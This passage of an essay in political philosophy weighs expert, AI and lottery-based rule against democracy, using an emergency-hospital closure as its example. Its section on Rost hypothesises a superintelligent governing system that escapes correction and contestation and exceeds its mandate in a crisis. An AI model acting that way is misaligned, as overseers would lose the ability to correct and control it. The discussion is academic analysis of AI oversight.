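Estlund imagines a country that gives rural voters less power, and considers whether their understanding of rural life is a reason to restore their power. He concludes that this would also be an invidious comparison, since rural people might be tradition-bound or irrationally fond of open spaces. He is less confident about this case and says he might reconsider. But if he is right, the assembly's supporters cannot defend its power by arguing that villagers understand distance better than doctors do.

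### Epistemic proceduralism

If superior wisdom cannot justify political power, democracy must justify it in some other way. For Estlund, fairness is not enough, since a coin toss is fair. On his view, *epistemic proceduralism*, laws are legitimate because of the procedure that produced them, and part of what makes the procedure suitable is its tendency to reach good decisions. The claim that it does better than a random choice must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. The procedure must also be the best, or nearly the best, of those that meet this test.

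Estlund defines "better than random" by two comparisons. A procedure should be more likely to enact a proposal that justice requires than to enact proposals in general, and the laws it enacts should be more likely to be permissible than proposals in general. Suppose that out of 100 proposals, justice requires 20, forbids 40 and leaves 40 optional, and that a legislature enacts 30. If it chose at random, it would on average enact 6 of the 20 required laws, and 60% of its laws would be permissible. A legislature that enacted 10 required laws, 14 optional ones and 6 forbidden ones would do better than chance on both measures, with 4 more required laws and 80% of its laws permissible.

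The 6 unjust laws would still generally be legitimate, like a jury's mistaken verdict after a proper trial. If a properly working democracy sets your taxes somewhat too high, you should pay them, though you may still think the majority was wrong. Estlund doesn't try to specify fully the limits of this legitimacy, but no vote could make it legitimate to boil criminals in oil or to take the vote away from a minority.

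A wise council might have passed 16 of the required laws and only 2 of the forbidden ones. Estlund does not deny that such councils could exist, but he claims that their superiority would be open to qualified objection, while democracy's more modest advantage over chance would not. He claims little accuracy for democracy and even rejects the best-known mathematical argument that large electorates are nearly always right, partly because voters with systematically mistaken beliefs can do worse than a coin flip.

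Estlund contrasts his view with Rousseau's, on which a law is legitimate only if it is correct, and outvoted citizens must conclude that they were mistaken. He doubts that people should surrender their moral judgment to the majority like this. He imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each bearing a moral statement. You know that 999 of the statements are true. You draw a card that reads, "Physician-assisted suicide is sometimes morally permissible", a question on which you had no firm opinion. Estlund thinks it is unclear whether you now have a good reason to accept the statement, although it would be irresponsible to doubt a physicist who was right as often. He admits that he finds this puzzling. The card does not help you understand why the statement is true, but it seems strong evidence that it is. Epistemic proceduralism does not depend on the example, because it requires outvoted citizens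 to comply with the law but not to change their minds.

Estlund uses what he calls *normative consent* to explain why people also have a duty to obey legitimate laws. Suppose a friend who has recently done you many favours asks you to help clean her garage under her direction. If it would be wrong to refuse, he thinks you are as bound to follow her directions as if you had agreed, though she may not force you. He argues that it would similarly be wrong to refuse the authority of a well-functioning democracy. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* objects that this reasoning would bind people to whichever procedure best solves the moral problems at stake, which may not be democracy. The natural reply for Estlund is that people could reasonably deny that the other procedure was better, so his account of the duty to obey also depends on acceptability.

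### Does the same test defeat democracy?

In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan argues that the demographic objection would defeat democracy as well. He proposes a *viability constraint*, under which an objection to one political arrangement is unsound if it would also rule out every other plausible one. Anarchists might welcome an objection that ruled out all government, but Estlund believes some governments are legitimate.

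Mulligan then makes a demographic objection to democracy. He grants that large groups can be wise, but argues that electorates may have biases that cancel this benefit. He cites four that Caplan identified in American voters, who underestimate the benefits of markets, of dealing with foreigners and of saving labour, and are too pessimistic about the economy. He also cites studies showing that racial prejudice cost Barack Obama votes in the 2008 presidential election. People may dispute these findings, but Mulligan only needs to show that believing them is reasonable. He has more evidence for his objection than Estlund has for conjectural features, which by definition nobody has identified.

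Estlund anticipates this challenge. He agrees that the majority rules the minority in a democracy, and that this needs a justification acceptable to all qualified views. But he argues that unequal voting needs an additional justification, because it permanently places some people under others by law, whereas an outvoted citizen loses one decision and may be in the majority on the next. If nobody can justify that extra subordination, it should not exist, which leaves equal voting.

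Mulligan makes several replies of uneven strength. He says that if universal suffrage is the default, Mill's scheme should qualify, since it gives everyone a vote. But Estlund's default is equal suffrage, which Mill's scheme doesn't provide. Mulligan also complains that American democracy is itself invidious, because demagogues insult thoughtful people and hold power over them. But he uses the word in a different sense from Estlund, who is concerned with claims about wisdom that people use to justify power.

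Mulligan's point about officials is better. Federal agencies make rules that bind every American, and voters have only remote control over them. Estlund says he is not sure he would want to reject the extra power of judges, legislators and appointed officials. His argument therefore doesn't show that a hospital panel may never decide. An elected legislature could give the panel the decision and keep the power to take it back. The panel's power would then come from the legislature's vote, and its members' claim to know best would give them no independent right to rule.

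The default argument also leaves Mulligan's main challenge partly unanswered. It explains why citizens need no special reason not to rank one another, but Estlund still has to show that nobody could reasonably doubt that democracy does better than chance. Jay reports that Estlund relies on democracy's ability to avoid what he calls primary bads, such as famine, war and genocide. A reader of Caplan could accept this and still think voters do worse than chance on trade policy. So Estlund probably has to say that avoiding disasters matters more than getting trade policy right, and that no qualified view could deny this.

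Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, objects more strongly to the appeal to conjectural features. He argues that if people must choose between equal and unequal voting, an objection to one counts only if there is some reason to think it doesn't apply to the other. Anyone who suspects that the educated have an unknown bias could just as well suspect the whole electorate of having one. Estlund can reply that these suspicions cancel out, and that equal voting wins by default. But then the case for democracy over epistocracy rests on the idea that nobody should be permanently subordinate to anyone else without a good reason, rather than on the quality of decisions.

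Lippert-Rasmussen also points out that traits associated with education can help as well as harm. Educated people might be less racist than others, which would strengthen the case for giving them more votes. If good surveys showed this and found no offsetting bias, it would be hard to call someone reasonable who still insisted that educated people had some unknown flaw. Mulligan likewise thinks a reasonable objection needs some evidence, though not decisive evidence. They seem right, because if an unsupported suspicion can defeat a justification, it can defeat the justification for any arrangement. But if Estlund requires evidence, he can no longer rule out every epistocracy in advance. He can still object to a panel whose members have visible interests or an untested record, but his case against a panel that had passed many independent checks would be much weaker.

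Two further examples suggest that Estlund already accepts some epistocracy. One is the voting age, which Brennan also raises. Estlund might reply that nobody can reasonably deny a small child's incapacity, and that children grow up, but this reply is weak for a sixteen-year-old. Lippert-Rasmussen also imagines a country where nearly everyone is a Nazi. Nazi objections carry no weight for Estlund, so his requirement would not stop the few decent citizens from ruling on the grounds that they know better. He could accept this, but he and epistocrats would then disagree partly about who is incompetent enough to be ruled by others.

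Lippert-Rasmussen agrees with Estlund that expertise does not always justify authority, but offers a simpler reason. The wise may choose the best option available to them, yet have worse options than a democratic body. Suppose the panel's plan would save 12 lives a year with full cooperation, but if the panel imposes it, half the nurses resign and it saves only 5. The assembly chooses a less efficient plan that would save 8, and the nurses stay because they had a say. The panel knows more about hospitals, but the region does better if the assembly decides. This argument does not rely on a controversial theory of justification, but it does depend on how people respond, so it does not support the assembly's authority if the nurses would cooperate either way.

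Someone who rejects Estlund's acceptability requirement can still deny the panel a right to rule, because other philosophers challenge the step from expertise to authority on different grounds. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, argues that an expert's authority can be justified only as a remedy for other people's unreliability, and that the remedy fails if obeying the expert raises much the same problems. If villagers cannot judge hospital plans and are equally bad at judging which experts to trust, obeying experts will not help them much. Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, argues that nobody has sufficiently robust expertise on many complex political questions.

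### Ranking an AI above everyone

Estlund's argument concerns human rulers, so it needs extending to cover AI. Suppose the ministry proposes to let an AI system decide about the emergency departments because the system judges such questions better than any human. The proposal ranks no citizen above another. A villager and a professor of medicine are both less competent than the system, and perhaps neither has reason to feel insulted. Donahue has claimed that several standard objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by AI.

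Estlund finds these comparisons unacceptable because reasonable people can deny that the proposed rulers are wiser, not because the comparisons are insulting. People can deny it of a machine too. A villager can accept that the system predicts deaths very accurately and still doubt that it gives the right weight to an hour's drive in labour. The demographic objection also has a counterpart, since whatever training makes a system good at medical prediction may also give it a hidden tendency to neglect harms that hospitals do not record. Better testing would reduce the grounds for reasonable suspicion but is unlikely to remove them soon.

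Estlund stipulates that 999 of the cards in his deck are true. No test could establish the same about an AI system's moral conclusions, so even a system with an excellent record on moral questions is less like the deck than it might seem. In later work, Estlund considered how much a very large gap in competence matters.

Relying on an AI also still involves comparing people, because somebody has to choose the system, train it and interpret its results. In the hospital case, a developer decides which data to use, and the panel decides how many extra minutes of travel are worth one life saved. Suppose the model recommends closing the departments if the panel sets that figure at 100,000 patient-minutes, but keeping them open if the figure is 50,000. When the panel says that the villagers should defer to the AI, it is partly asking them to defer to its own judgment about that figure. If its reason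 is that experts choose such figures more wisely, it is making the kind of comparison that Estlund rules out.

The region could remove much of this difficulty by giving those choices to people whose power doesn't rest on a claim to wisdom. An elected council could choose the system, publicly set the value of travel time and keep the right to replace the system. The system would then hold delegated power, like the judges and officials whose power Estlund is reluctant to reject. Citizens could still object to particular results, but they would not have to accept that the developer or the panel was wiser than them.

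### Power for 101 citizens

The assembly looks vulnerable to the same objection. Its 101 members are the only people in the region who can overrule the panel. If the region has 400,000 adults, fewer than one in 3,900 holds this power.

An equal lottery answers much of the objection, because it does not select members for their wisdom. Everyone has the same chance of a seat, and those drawn hold power for one decision before returning to ordinary life, so the law does not permanently place anyone under anyone else. Estlund describes juries at their best as demographically neutral, and thinks this protects them from objections to comparing citizens' wisdom. The draw can still produce an imbalance by chance. If villagers make up 40% of the population, they will hold roughly 31 to 50 of the 101 seats in 19 draws out of 20. But nobody can plan the imbalance, and it does not consistently favour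 one side.

Relying on volunteers can undo some of this neutrality. If only one invited person in twenty agrees to serve, the assembly may contain too many people who are retired or already angry about the closure. Organisers can adjust the sample for age and education, just as Estlund's epistocrat adjusts the group of educated voters, but neither can correct for traits they cannot measure. Paying members and requiring employers to give them leave would help, though compulsory service, as with juries, would help more.

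Supporters of the assembly's power can also end up relying on a comparison of who judges better. Suppose the region holds a referendum in which most voters favour closure, and the assembly overrules them because its members have heard the evidence. Its supporters would then be claiming that 101 informed citizens judge better than everyone else, which the other voters could reasonably deny. The assembly can overrule the panel without that claim, because the panel has no right of its own to impose closure and a lottery gives every citizen an equal chance of a say.

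Even so, the lottery only makes the assembly's selection fair. Estlund defines democracy as the collective authorisation of laws and policies by the people subject to them, and a minister who convenes an assembly on her own initiative lacks that authorisation. An elected legislature could supply it by passing a law that defined the assembly's powers. The assembly would also have to do better than chance in a way that no qualified view could deny. If its members voted without listening to the witnesses, it would be no better than drawing lots between the two plans, which would cost less.

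## Equality, non-domination and collective responsibility

Estlund's defence of democracy still depends partly on accuracy, because a procedure that did no better than chance would fail his test. Other philosophers defend popular control on grounds that would hold even if the hospital panel were always right. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) draws this distinction in the debate over who should choose the values of AI systems. Leaving the choice to experts might lead to bad results, such as greater inequality. It might also impose values on people or dominate them, which would be wrong whatever the results.

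Imposition and domination could call for remedies of very different strength. If the region's residents have only a *right to reasons*, the panel must explain why it wants to close the departments, but may then close them. A *right to contest* lets residents make somebody, such as a court or the panel itself, reconsider the plan, but doesn't let them decide the outcome. A *power to overrule* lets them replace the panel's decision with their own. These remedies are easy to confuse, because someone who complains that nobody listened to her could be asking for any of them.

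### Christiano's public equality

The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that a just society advances everyone's interests equally. But people disagree about what this requires, and anyone can misjudge other people's interests. Even if the panel gives every resident's interests equal weight and correctly concludes that the departments should close, a villager who will now live an hour from help cannot see that the panel was fair. It may look to her as if the ministry has sacrificed the villages to the town.

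Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, therefore argues that a society must treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see, which he calls *public equality*. Because residents disagree about which hospital policies are fair, no policy can achieve this, but an equal say in the decision can, since a resident who loses the vote still knows that her vote counted as much as anyone else's. Public equality also requires liberal rights, such as freedom of conscience and expression, and a minimum of economic resources. Within that framework, citizens may pursue their own controversial ideas of justice.

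Making the panel more accurate would not help the villager, because she still couldn't see that it was fair. Relying on AI could make this worse. Rost points out that people governed by a system far more capable than themselves might be unable to tell whether it was treating them as equals, even if it was.

Christiano lets experts overrule the public in some cases. He thinks democratic decisions have authority because they treat people publicly as equals, so a legislature that knowingly violates core democratic or liberal rights loses all authority over that decision. Even a small, clear violation, such as forbidding one innocent citizen to vote in an election or two, can therefore justify overturning the decision. If the decision still had some authority, that authority might outweigh so small an injustice. Whether a country should give its courts this power depends on whether they reliably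 strike down laws that violate public equality and leave other laws alone. Even when a court is right to intervene, Christiano thinks something is lost, because it would have been better if the legislature had made the right decision itself.

Closing an emergency department doesn't normally violate anyone's basic rights, so Christiano would leave the question to democratic decision. His argument supports a power to overrule the panel, since an explanation from the panel would still leave the villager without an equal say. But that power belongs to all the residents or their elected representatives. An equal chance of joining the assembly didn't give the 399,899 adults outside it an equal say in its decisions.

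Christiano also thinks democracy is inherently just where people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops, though it may be just elsewhere too. Modern states often meet this condition, because nearly all of each person's basic interests depend on the same laws, courts and public services. Stakes in a single decision can be much less equal. A villager may lose far more from the closure than a townsperson gains, so equal votes on that question alone are harder to defend than equal votes for a legislature that decides all such questions.

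### Viehoff's argument from equal relationships

In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff (2014) argues that Christiano may have shown why democratic institutions are valuable, but not why anyone must obey them. An outvoted villager can respect her neighbours' capacity for judgment by protecting their freedom to speak and to run their own lives. She can't honestly obey them out of respect for the correctness of their judgment, because she thinks they are wrong. Obedience also does little for anyone's autonomy. In a region of 400,000 adults, each voter gains a 1 in 400,000 share of control over everyone's emergency care and gives others nearly all the control over her own. The autonomy point is stronger for a law about religious dress than for a hospital plan, because no villager could run an emergency department alone, so she has little control to lose.

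Viehoff's argument begins with friendship and marriage. Parents may care about a child's interests as much as their own without being the child's equals, because the parents make the decisions. Equals also need roughly equal power over their shared life, a condition Viehoff calls *nonsubjection*. Superior knowledge can threaten this condition, as when a couple want a Christian marriage and the wife, a church deacon, knows much more than her husband about what that involves. They would come closer to their ideal if she made all the important decisions, but they would no longer be equals. Viehoff thinks they have reason to share the decisions even if some decisions are worse as a result. He allows that decision quality sometimes matters more, but the couple would then have reason to regret giving up their equality.

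Viehoff extends the ideal to fellow citizens, partly because politics affects private life. If husbands had more power than wives over the law of marriage, for example, they would also have more power within their marriages. Citizens who disagree still need common rules, and if each side pushed for its own, the richer or better-connected side would tend to win. They can settle the matter without using such advantages by obeying a procedure that gives everyone an equal say. Viehoff thinks this is why democratic decisions can bind even people who rightly think them mistaken.

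On this view, the panel's members should not turn their expertise into lasting control over their neighbours, but they could still run the hospitals from day to day. Viehoff notes that a wife who lets her husband make the decisions because she doesn't care about them may still be his equal, provided she could take equal control if she did care. Similarly, residents could leave hospital planning to the panel for years and remain its members' equals, as long as they had the power to overrule it when a decision mattered to them, even if they rarely used that power.

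Viehoff's argument leaves more room for rule by AI than this suggests. He thinks two people can remain equals while submitting their disputes to an impartial arbitrator, because the arbitrator is not part of their relationship. People may prefer to govern themselves, but he does not think self-rule is what makes an egalitarian procedure binding. A perfectly impartial AI system might therefore decide about the hospitals without placing any resident above another. The panel's system is unlikely to qualify, because its developer and the officials who use it have power over other people, and anyone who can steer an arbitrator gains an advantage through it. In later work, Estlund argues that the epistocrat's challenge also applies to theories based on equal power or a right against social hierarchy.

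### Pettit's non-domination

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would object even to an impartial arbitrator if people could not control it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another if he has the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's life, whether or not he uses it. The usual example is a slave whose master is kind and never gives orders. The slave is still unfree because the master could start giving them tomorrow.

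Even a benevolent ruler dominates its subjects if they cannot contest its power. Suppose the ministry lets an AI system decide on hospital closures, and every decision turns out well. If nobody can challenge or reverse those decisions, the residents' safety depends on the system continuing to behave well, and on a developer whose next update could change that behaviour. According to Rost, Pettit holds that a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they have "equally shared control" over those in power.

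Rost's account of the European Union shows why a right to object may not be enough on its own. National parliaments can object that the EU is legislating on a matter it should leave to member states. If parliaments holding at least a third of the votes object within eight weeks, the European Commission must review its proposal, but it may go ahead anyway. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposed law on the right to collective action. The Commission did not accept their objections. It withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because governments did not support it.

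So Pettit's argument requires that someone outside the panel have the power to uphold a challenge to its decisions. A court that could quash a closure decided for improper reasons would partly meet this requirement, as would a legislature that could replace the panel. The assembly could also hold this power, but it would itself dominate people if nobody could challenge its votes. If any 51 of its members could keep the departments open for whatever reason they liked, they would have unchecked power over patients who would be safer in the larger hospital. Pettit's argument therefore supports a right to contest decisions, backed by an accountable body, not necessarily the assembly, that can overrule them.

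### Rost's six dimensions

Pettit's test also assumes that minds are roughly comparable, which Rost says theories of government take for granted. To see what happens when they are not, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with authority over a limited field, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or replace the system, and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate, so the exercise concerns problems that would remain even if its aims were acceptable.

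Rost assesses the arrangement on six dimensions and treats each as a necessary condition.

| Dimension | Requirement | Result for the superintelligent system |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the justifications for its decisions | Structural failure that requires new theory |
| Accountability | It discloses and explains its decisions and can face sanctions | Failure that technical progress might remedy |
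| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct it or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might remedy |
| Non-domination | Citizens can contest and restrain its power | Structural failure that requires new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Structural failure that better institutions might remedy |
| Institutional resilience | Government can continue if it fails | Structural failure that better institutions might remedy |

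The argument that legitimacy fails depends on distinguishing hidden reasoning from reasoning that people cannot understand. American courts have used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its developer kept the method secret, but disclosure would have let people examine it. Publishing a superintelligent system's reasoning would not help if no human could understand it. Non-domination fails for a related reason. The usual remedies for an overbearing institution are to replace its officials or narrow its mandate, but neither would reduce the gap in ability that gives the system its power.

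Subsidiarity would probably fail more gradually. Legislatures would see the system doing well and give it more tasks, and in a crisis it might exceed its mandate and get approval afterwards. Each step could be sensible, yet local governments might eventually have little left to decide. Resilience fails because so much would depend on one system. Rost suggests that several systems with different objectives might check one another, though the analysis covers only a single system.

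Rost also argues that safeguards which normally work separately would fail together if overseers could not judge a superintelligent system. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can still question its governors and choose their successors, so a weakness in one safeguard need not spread to the others. However, all of these safeguards depend on overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves.

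Critics might suspect that Rost built this conclusion in from the start, by taking conditions from theories that require comprehensible reasons and applying them to an incomprehensible ruler. Rost replies that the same conditions give varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely satisfy accountability, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligent ruler could have satisfied its conditions. Rost also replies, more convincingly, that each failure may reveal a fault in the theory as well as in the ruler. Someone who cares mainly about outcomes could conclude that legitimacy never required comprehensible reasons, and Rost leaves open whether such a theory could succeed.

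If Rost is right, a growing gap in ability would weaken a right to be given reasons before it weakened a power to overrule, because people can vote against a plan without understanding it. But an assembly that could not judge the system's plans could stop them but not replace them with anything better.

The hospital panel's advantage is much smaller, and the region can keep it manageable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS program if they received warnings about its limitations. Rost reads the ruling as letting the program inform sentences without determining them, which works only while judges can still form their own views. The assembly might preserve that ability by hiring independent analysts to check the panel's main assumptions, such as how many nurses would move to the larger hospital.

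### Donahue's objection from collective moral achievement

Rost's strongest objections would weaken if people could understand the system and contest its decisions. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025), Sean Donahue, a philosopher at the Australian National University, offers an objection to AI rule that does not depend on any defect in the ruler. He defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively, and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to it.

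Several of the objections seem to lose their force under this definition. Nobody would need an examination to find the competent citizens, because the AI judges better than all of them. Justifying its power would not require Estlund's invidious comparisons between citizens, and it would not belong to a social class whose interests it might favour. Democrats could not reply that a large group would judge better, since the definition makes the AI more accurate than any group. But these answers work only because Donahue stipulates that the AI is superior, and reasonable people could dispute that claim about any real system.

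Donahue thinks that once we set these objections aside, we can see that every form of epistocracy is flawed because it does not give a people, as opposed to its individual members, an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. He calls this the *Collective Moral Achievement Objection* and presents it as a new reason to value democracy.

Suppose the citizens of one country abolish slavery after decades of petitions, campaigns and votes, while in another country an AI ruler abolishes it in an afternoon. Individuals in the second country can still be brave or generous, for example by hiding a runaway the night before abolition. But its people did not end slavery themselves. However good the AI's decisions were, they would have almost no moral achievements of their own as a people.

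The example also shows that pursuing collective achievement can harm people. The enslaved people in the first country waited decades for their freedom, and could fairly say that their neighbours' moral record was not worth the delay. A people free to do right can also do wrong, and the victims often had little say. Donahue's objection gives a reason for democracy, but that reason would be hard to defend if it always outweighed the victims' interests. Because he asks only for an adequate opportunity, a people might also delegate many decisions and still decide enough for itself.

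Citizens who understood the case against slavery and voted to end it would deserve credit for that achievement even if an AI had advised them on how to do it. A right to reasons would only let them understand what the AI had achieved. A right to contest would give them some part in the result, and a power to block would let them refuse to take part in wrongs, but many achievements also involve choosing something new. Donahue's argument therefore supports giving the people the final say over at least some major moral questions, including the power to substitute their own answer. Weighing lives saved against villages left far from help is a moral question, though one closure would be a very small part of a nation's record.

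Donahue says his objection should guide the use of digital technology in politics, however proficient the technology becomes. Lazar and Manuali (2025) offer a more specific rule in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They would keep large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, well away from formal democratic decisions, but would use them to help citizens inform themselves and hold leaders to account. They discuss an experiment in which Fish and colleagues used one to write statements representing a group's opinions. In a follow-up check, 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Even if a model could predict the hospital assembly's vote perfectly, a ministry that acted on the prediction would be carrying out the members' wishes before they had decided anything.

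### Lafont's objection to blind deference

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) to giving assemblies chosen by lot the power to decide. Most residents do not hear the evidence, have no vote in the assembly and cannot remove its members. Lafont argues that asking them to obey its decisions is asking for blind deference, as it would be with a panel of experts. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) reports that she calls such a system "rule of the minority", even when that minority is a representative sample.

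Supporters of assemblies may answer that the members are ordinary people, who decide as everyone else would after hearing the evidence. Lafont replies that deliberation is meant to change the members' minds, so they may no longer think as the public does. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) makes a similar point about deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they discuss an issue. The results show what the public might think if it were better informed, not what it wants. If the assembly voted 60 to 41 to keep the departments open, a resident who was not there cannot know which side she would have joined.

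Lafont would still let assemblies contest official decisions and start a wider public debate. In the hospital case, assembly members could make the panel answer their criticisms but could not settle the matter.

Slater extends the objection to AI by considering a proposal from the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who would replace elected legislatures with bodies of about 300 people chosen by lot, each responsible for a single policy area. Guerrero argues that wealthy interests would find these bodies harder to capture, and that they might govern better and respond more closely to public opinion. Slater points out that if good government and responsiveness were all that mattered, an AI that did better on both should replace these bodies. Slater thinks both systems lack the public's authorisation, like an assistant who orders furniture without permission. She wrongs her employer even if the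 employer would have ordered the same furniture. If she has general permission to make such decisions, she does no wrong, but the employer still plays less of a part in them. Similarly, a single referendum that handed all future policy to an AI would leave the public with less of a part in making it.

Defenders of assemblies can reply that open selection, published reasons and referendums would restore public control, but these measures do different things. A public draw would let residents check that the minister had not picked her friends, but it would give them no influence over the members' decisions. If the assembly published its evidence and the arguments on each side, residents would defer less blindly, because they could find mistakes and campaign against the result. Its reasoning would probably also be easier to follow than a model's, since 101 ordinary people would have had to follow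 it first. But residents would still have to accept the result.

A referendum would let residents refuse. Slater thinks a community can authorise a proposal from an assembly or an AI by voting for it, as long as somebody can explain it well enough for voters to know what they are authorising. But if every decision went to a referendum, the electorate would be the overruling body and the assembly would only advise it. Brennan's worry about incentives would also return, because few of 400,000 voters would have much reason to study hospital plans. Many might defer to the assembly, though they would do so voluntarily.

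The region could instead let the assembly's decision stand unless enough residents demanded a referendum, perhaps 20,000 of them within 100 days. Swiss citizens have a similar power over new federal laws. Most decisions would take effect without a second vote, but residents who distrusted the assembly would have a way to put its decision to a popular vote. This would give them roughly the reserve power that Viehoff's account requires, but only if people with little money or free time could realistically collect the signatures.

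Lafont's objection also has less force against an assembly that can only block. If the members wrote their own hospital plan, everyone else would have to live under new arrangements devised by 101 strangers, whereas if they rejected the closure, the region would keep departments that earlier governments had approved and a later one could still close. People who would have been safer with the larger hospital could reasonably complain, and the ministry should be able to put its plan to the voters. But Lafont's objection does not support letting the panel impose that plan, because residents did not elect the panel either and never had a chance of being drawn to sit on it.

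## Landemore's case that diverse groups judge better than able individuals

The theorists of equality and non-domination would defend popular control even if the hospital panel always judged better than the public. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, thinks a society can have both legitimacy and accuracy. She argues that a group that includes everyone on equal terms tends to find better answers than a smaller group of able people. Her claim is bolder than Estlund's, since he asks only that democracy do better than chance.

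Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, sets out Landemore's argument at length before attacking it. Landemore treats democracy as inclusive, equal deliberation followed by majority rule. Her defence of majority rule draws partly on the Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns the accuracy of large groups of independent voters. Her case for deliberation depends on *cognitive diversity*, meaning that people use different models of the world to see problems and make predictions. She holds that this diversity matters more to how well a group solves problems than the competence of its individual members.

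Landemore would include everyone in political decisions because nobody can predict which problems a country will face over the next twenty years, or choose in advance the people whose ways of thinking will help most. Where a whole population cannot deliberate together, she would replace elected representatives with people chosen by lot.

### The Hong–Page theorem

Landemore relies on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 under the slogan "diversity trumps ability". Hong and Page treat problem-solving as a search among possible answers, each with a score. A searcher starts from some answer and improves it until she reaches a *local optimum*, an answer she cannot improve even though better ones exist. Another searcher then continues from that answer, and the group stops when none of its members can improve it.

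The theorem needs these conditions:

- All the searchers score answers in the same way, no two answers have the same score, and one answer is therefore best.
- No searcher ever replaces an answer with a worse one, and a second attempt by the same searcher adds nothing to the first.
- The problem is hard, so every searcher fails to reach the best answer from at least one starting point.
- For every answer except the best, at least one searcher can improve on it.
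- One searcher has a higher average score than all the others.
- The pool is large enough to supply any number of searchers, including identical copies of each.

A small example using Romaniega's numbers shows how the conditions work. Suppose a region is considering four plans for emergency care. A doctor, an ambulance driver and an accountant each try to improve whichever plan they receive.

| Starting plan | Score | Doctor ends at | Driver ends at | Accountant ends at |
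|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | B | A | B |
| B | 1/2 | B | C | B |
| C | 3/4 | D | C | C |
| D | 1 | D | D | D |

If all four starting plans are equally likely, the doctor's average score is 3/4, and the driver and the accountant average 11/16 each. Three copies of the doctor still average 3/4, because they all get stuck on plan B. But the doctor, the driver and the accountant together always reach plan D. Starting from A, the doctor moves to B, the driver moves to C, and the doctor then moves to D.

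The accountant adds nothing here, because the doctor can make every improvement the accountant can. The driver matters because she can improve plan B, which the other two cannot. Romaniega says that in this example no group without the doctor can outperform him, but that is wrong if the measure is the average score. The driver and the accountant reach plan C from A, B or C, which gives them an average of 13/16, compared with the doctor's 12/16.

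The theorem compares two large groups of equal size. The first is a random draw of searchers, and the second is made up of the best searchers from a larger random draw. Hong and Page proved that, with probability one, there are group sizes for which the random group outperforms the group of the best.

Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, explains the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six searchers. Fifty throws have about a 99.9% chance of including every face, so a random group of fifty almost certainly contains all six searchers, and a group with all six always finds the best answer. In 10,000 throws, the best searcher will almost certainly come up more than fifty times, so the fifty best are all copies of that one searcher, who sometimes fails.

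### Thompson's critique

Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, thinks the theorem is trivial when stated this plainly. Hong and Page assume that everyone together can always solve the problem and that the best individual sometimes cannot. It follows almost immediately that the whole group, which includes the best individual, does better than copies of that individual.

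Page suggested that an employer choosing 200 people from thousands of smart applicants should look for diversity instead of just taking the highest scorers. Thompson replies that the theorem does not apply to hiring, because an employer cannot clone the applicants. The theorem also does not cover a group that leaves out part of the original pool.

She also found an error in the original statement. Hong and Page did not require every answer to have a different score. If plans B and C tie for second place, one searcher may move the group from B to C and another may move it back, so the group never reaches D.

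Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation. In the version Thompson describes, 2,000 points each had a value, and a searcher was a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, which gives 6,840 possible searchers. Ten searchers drawn at random did better together than the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but denies that diversity explains it. Hong and Page measured diversity by counting the positions at which two lists differ. In one of Thompson's runs, the random ten scored 131 and the best ten 120. But the groups she built to have the greatest possible diversity did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concludes that the simulation illustrates the well-known benefits of randomness in algorithms. She adds that Hong and Page could just as well have called their measure "hostility" and advised employers to hire people who dislike one another.

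This part of her critique is less secure than the mathematics. Hong and Page's measure of diversity gives the highest possible score to the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2, which contain the same steps in a different order. The groups she built to maximize that score may therefore not have explored much new ground. The philosopher Daniel Singer (2019) defends the original explanation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* and argues that the dispute depends on how one measures diversity. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* describes a plausible mechanism, in which the best searchers tend to use similar methods and get stuck in similar places, while a mixed group explores in more directions.

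How much diversity helps depends on the problem. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) varied how random the scores were and found that groups of the best searchers could beat diverse groups when similar answers had similar scores. Hospital planning probably lies between that case and fully random scores. Adding one more nurse usually has a predictable effect, but closing one department can overwhelm another.

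Landemore continued to rely on the theorem after Thompson's article. She has said that, where its conditions hold, a random group of people who think differently will do better than "a bunch of Einsteins". Romaniega objects that Hong and Page simply assume that any number of Einsteins can achieve no more than one. Real Einsteins would divide up the work. Though trivial, the theorem could be useful because it identifies what someone would have to show about a real group. But it does not prove that real democracies judge better than experts, so Landemore's argument needs evidence that they meet the theorem's conditions.

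The theorem also doesn't address overruling. Hong and Page's searchers all score answers the same way, so they accept every improvement and never disagree about the result. If the doctors on the hospital panel and the citizens in the assembly were like this, they should work on the plan together, each group taking over where the other got stuck. That is a good argument for letting citizens propose changes to the panel's plan before anyone votes, but not for letting either body overrule the other once they disagree.

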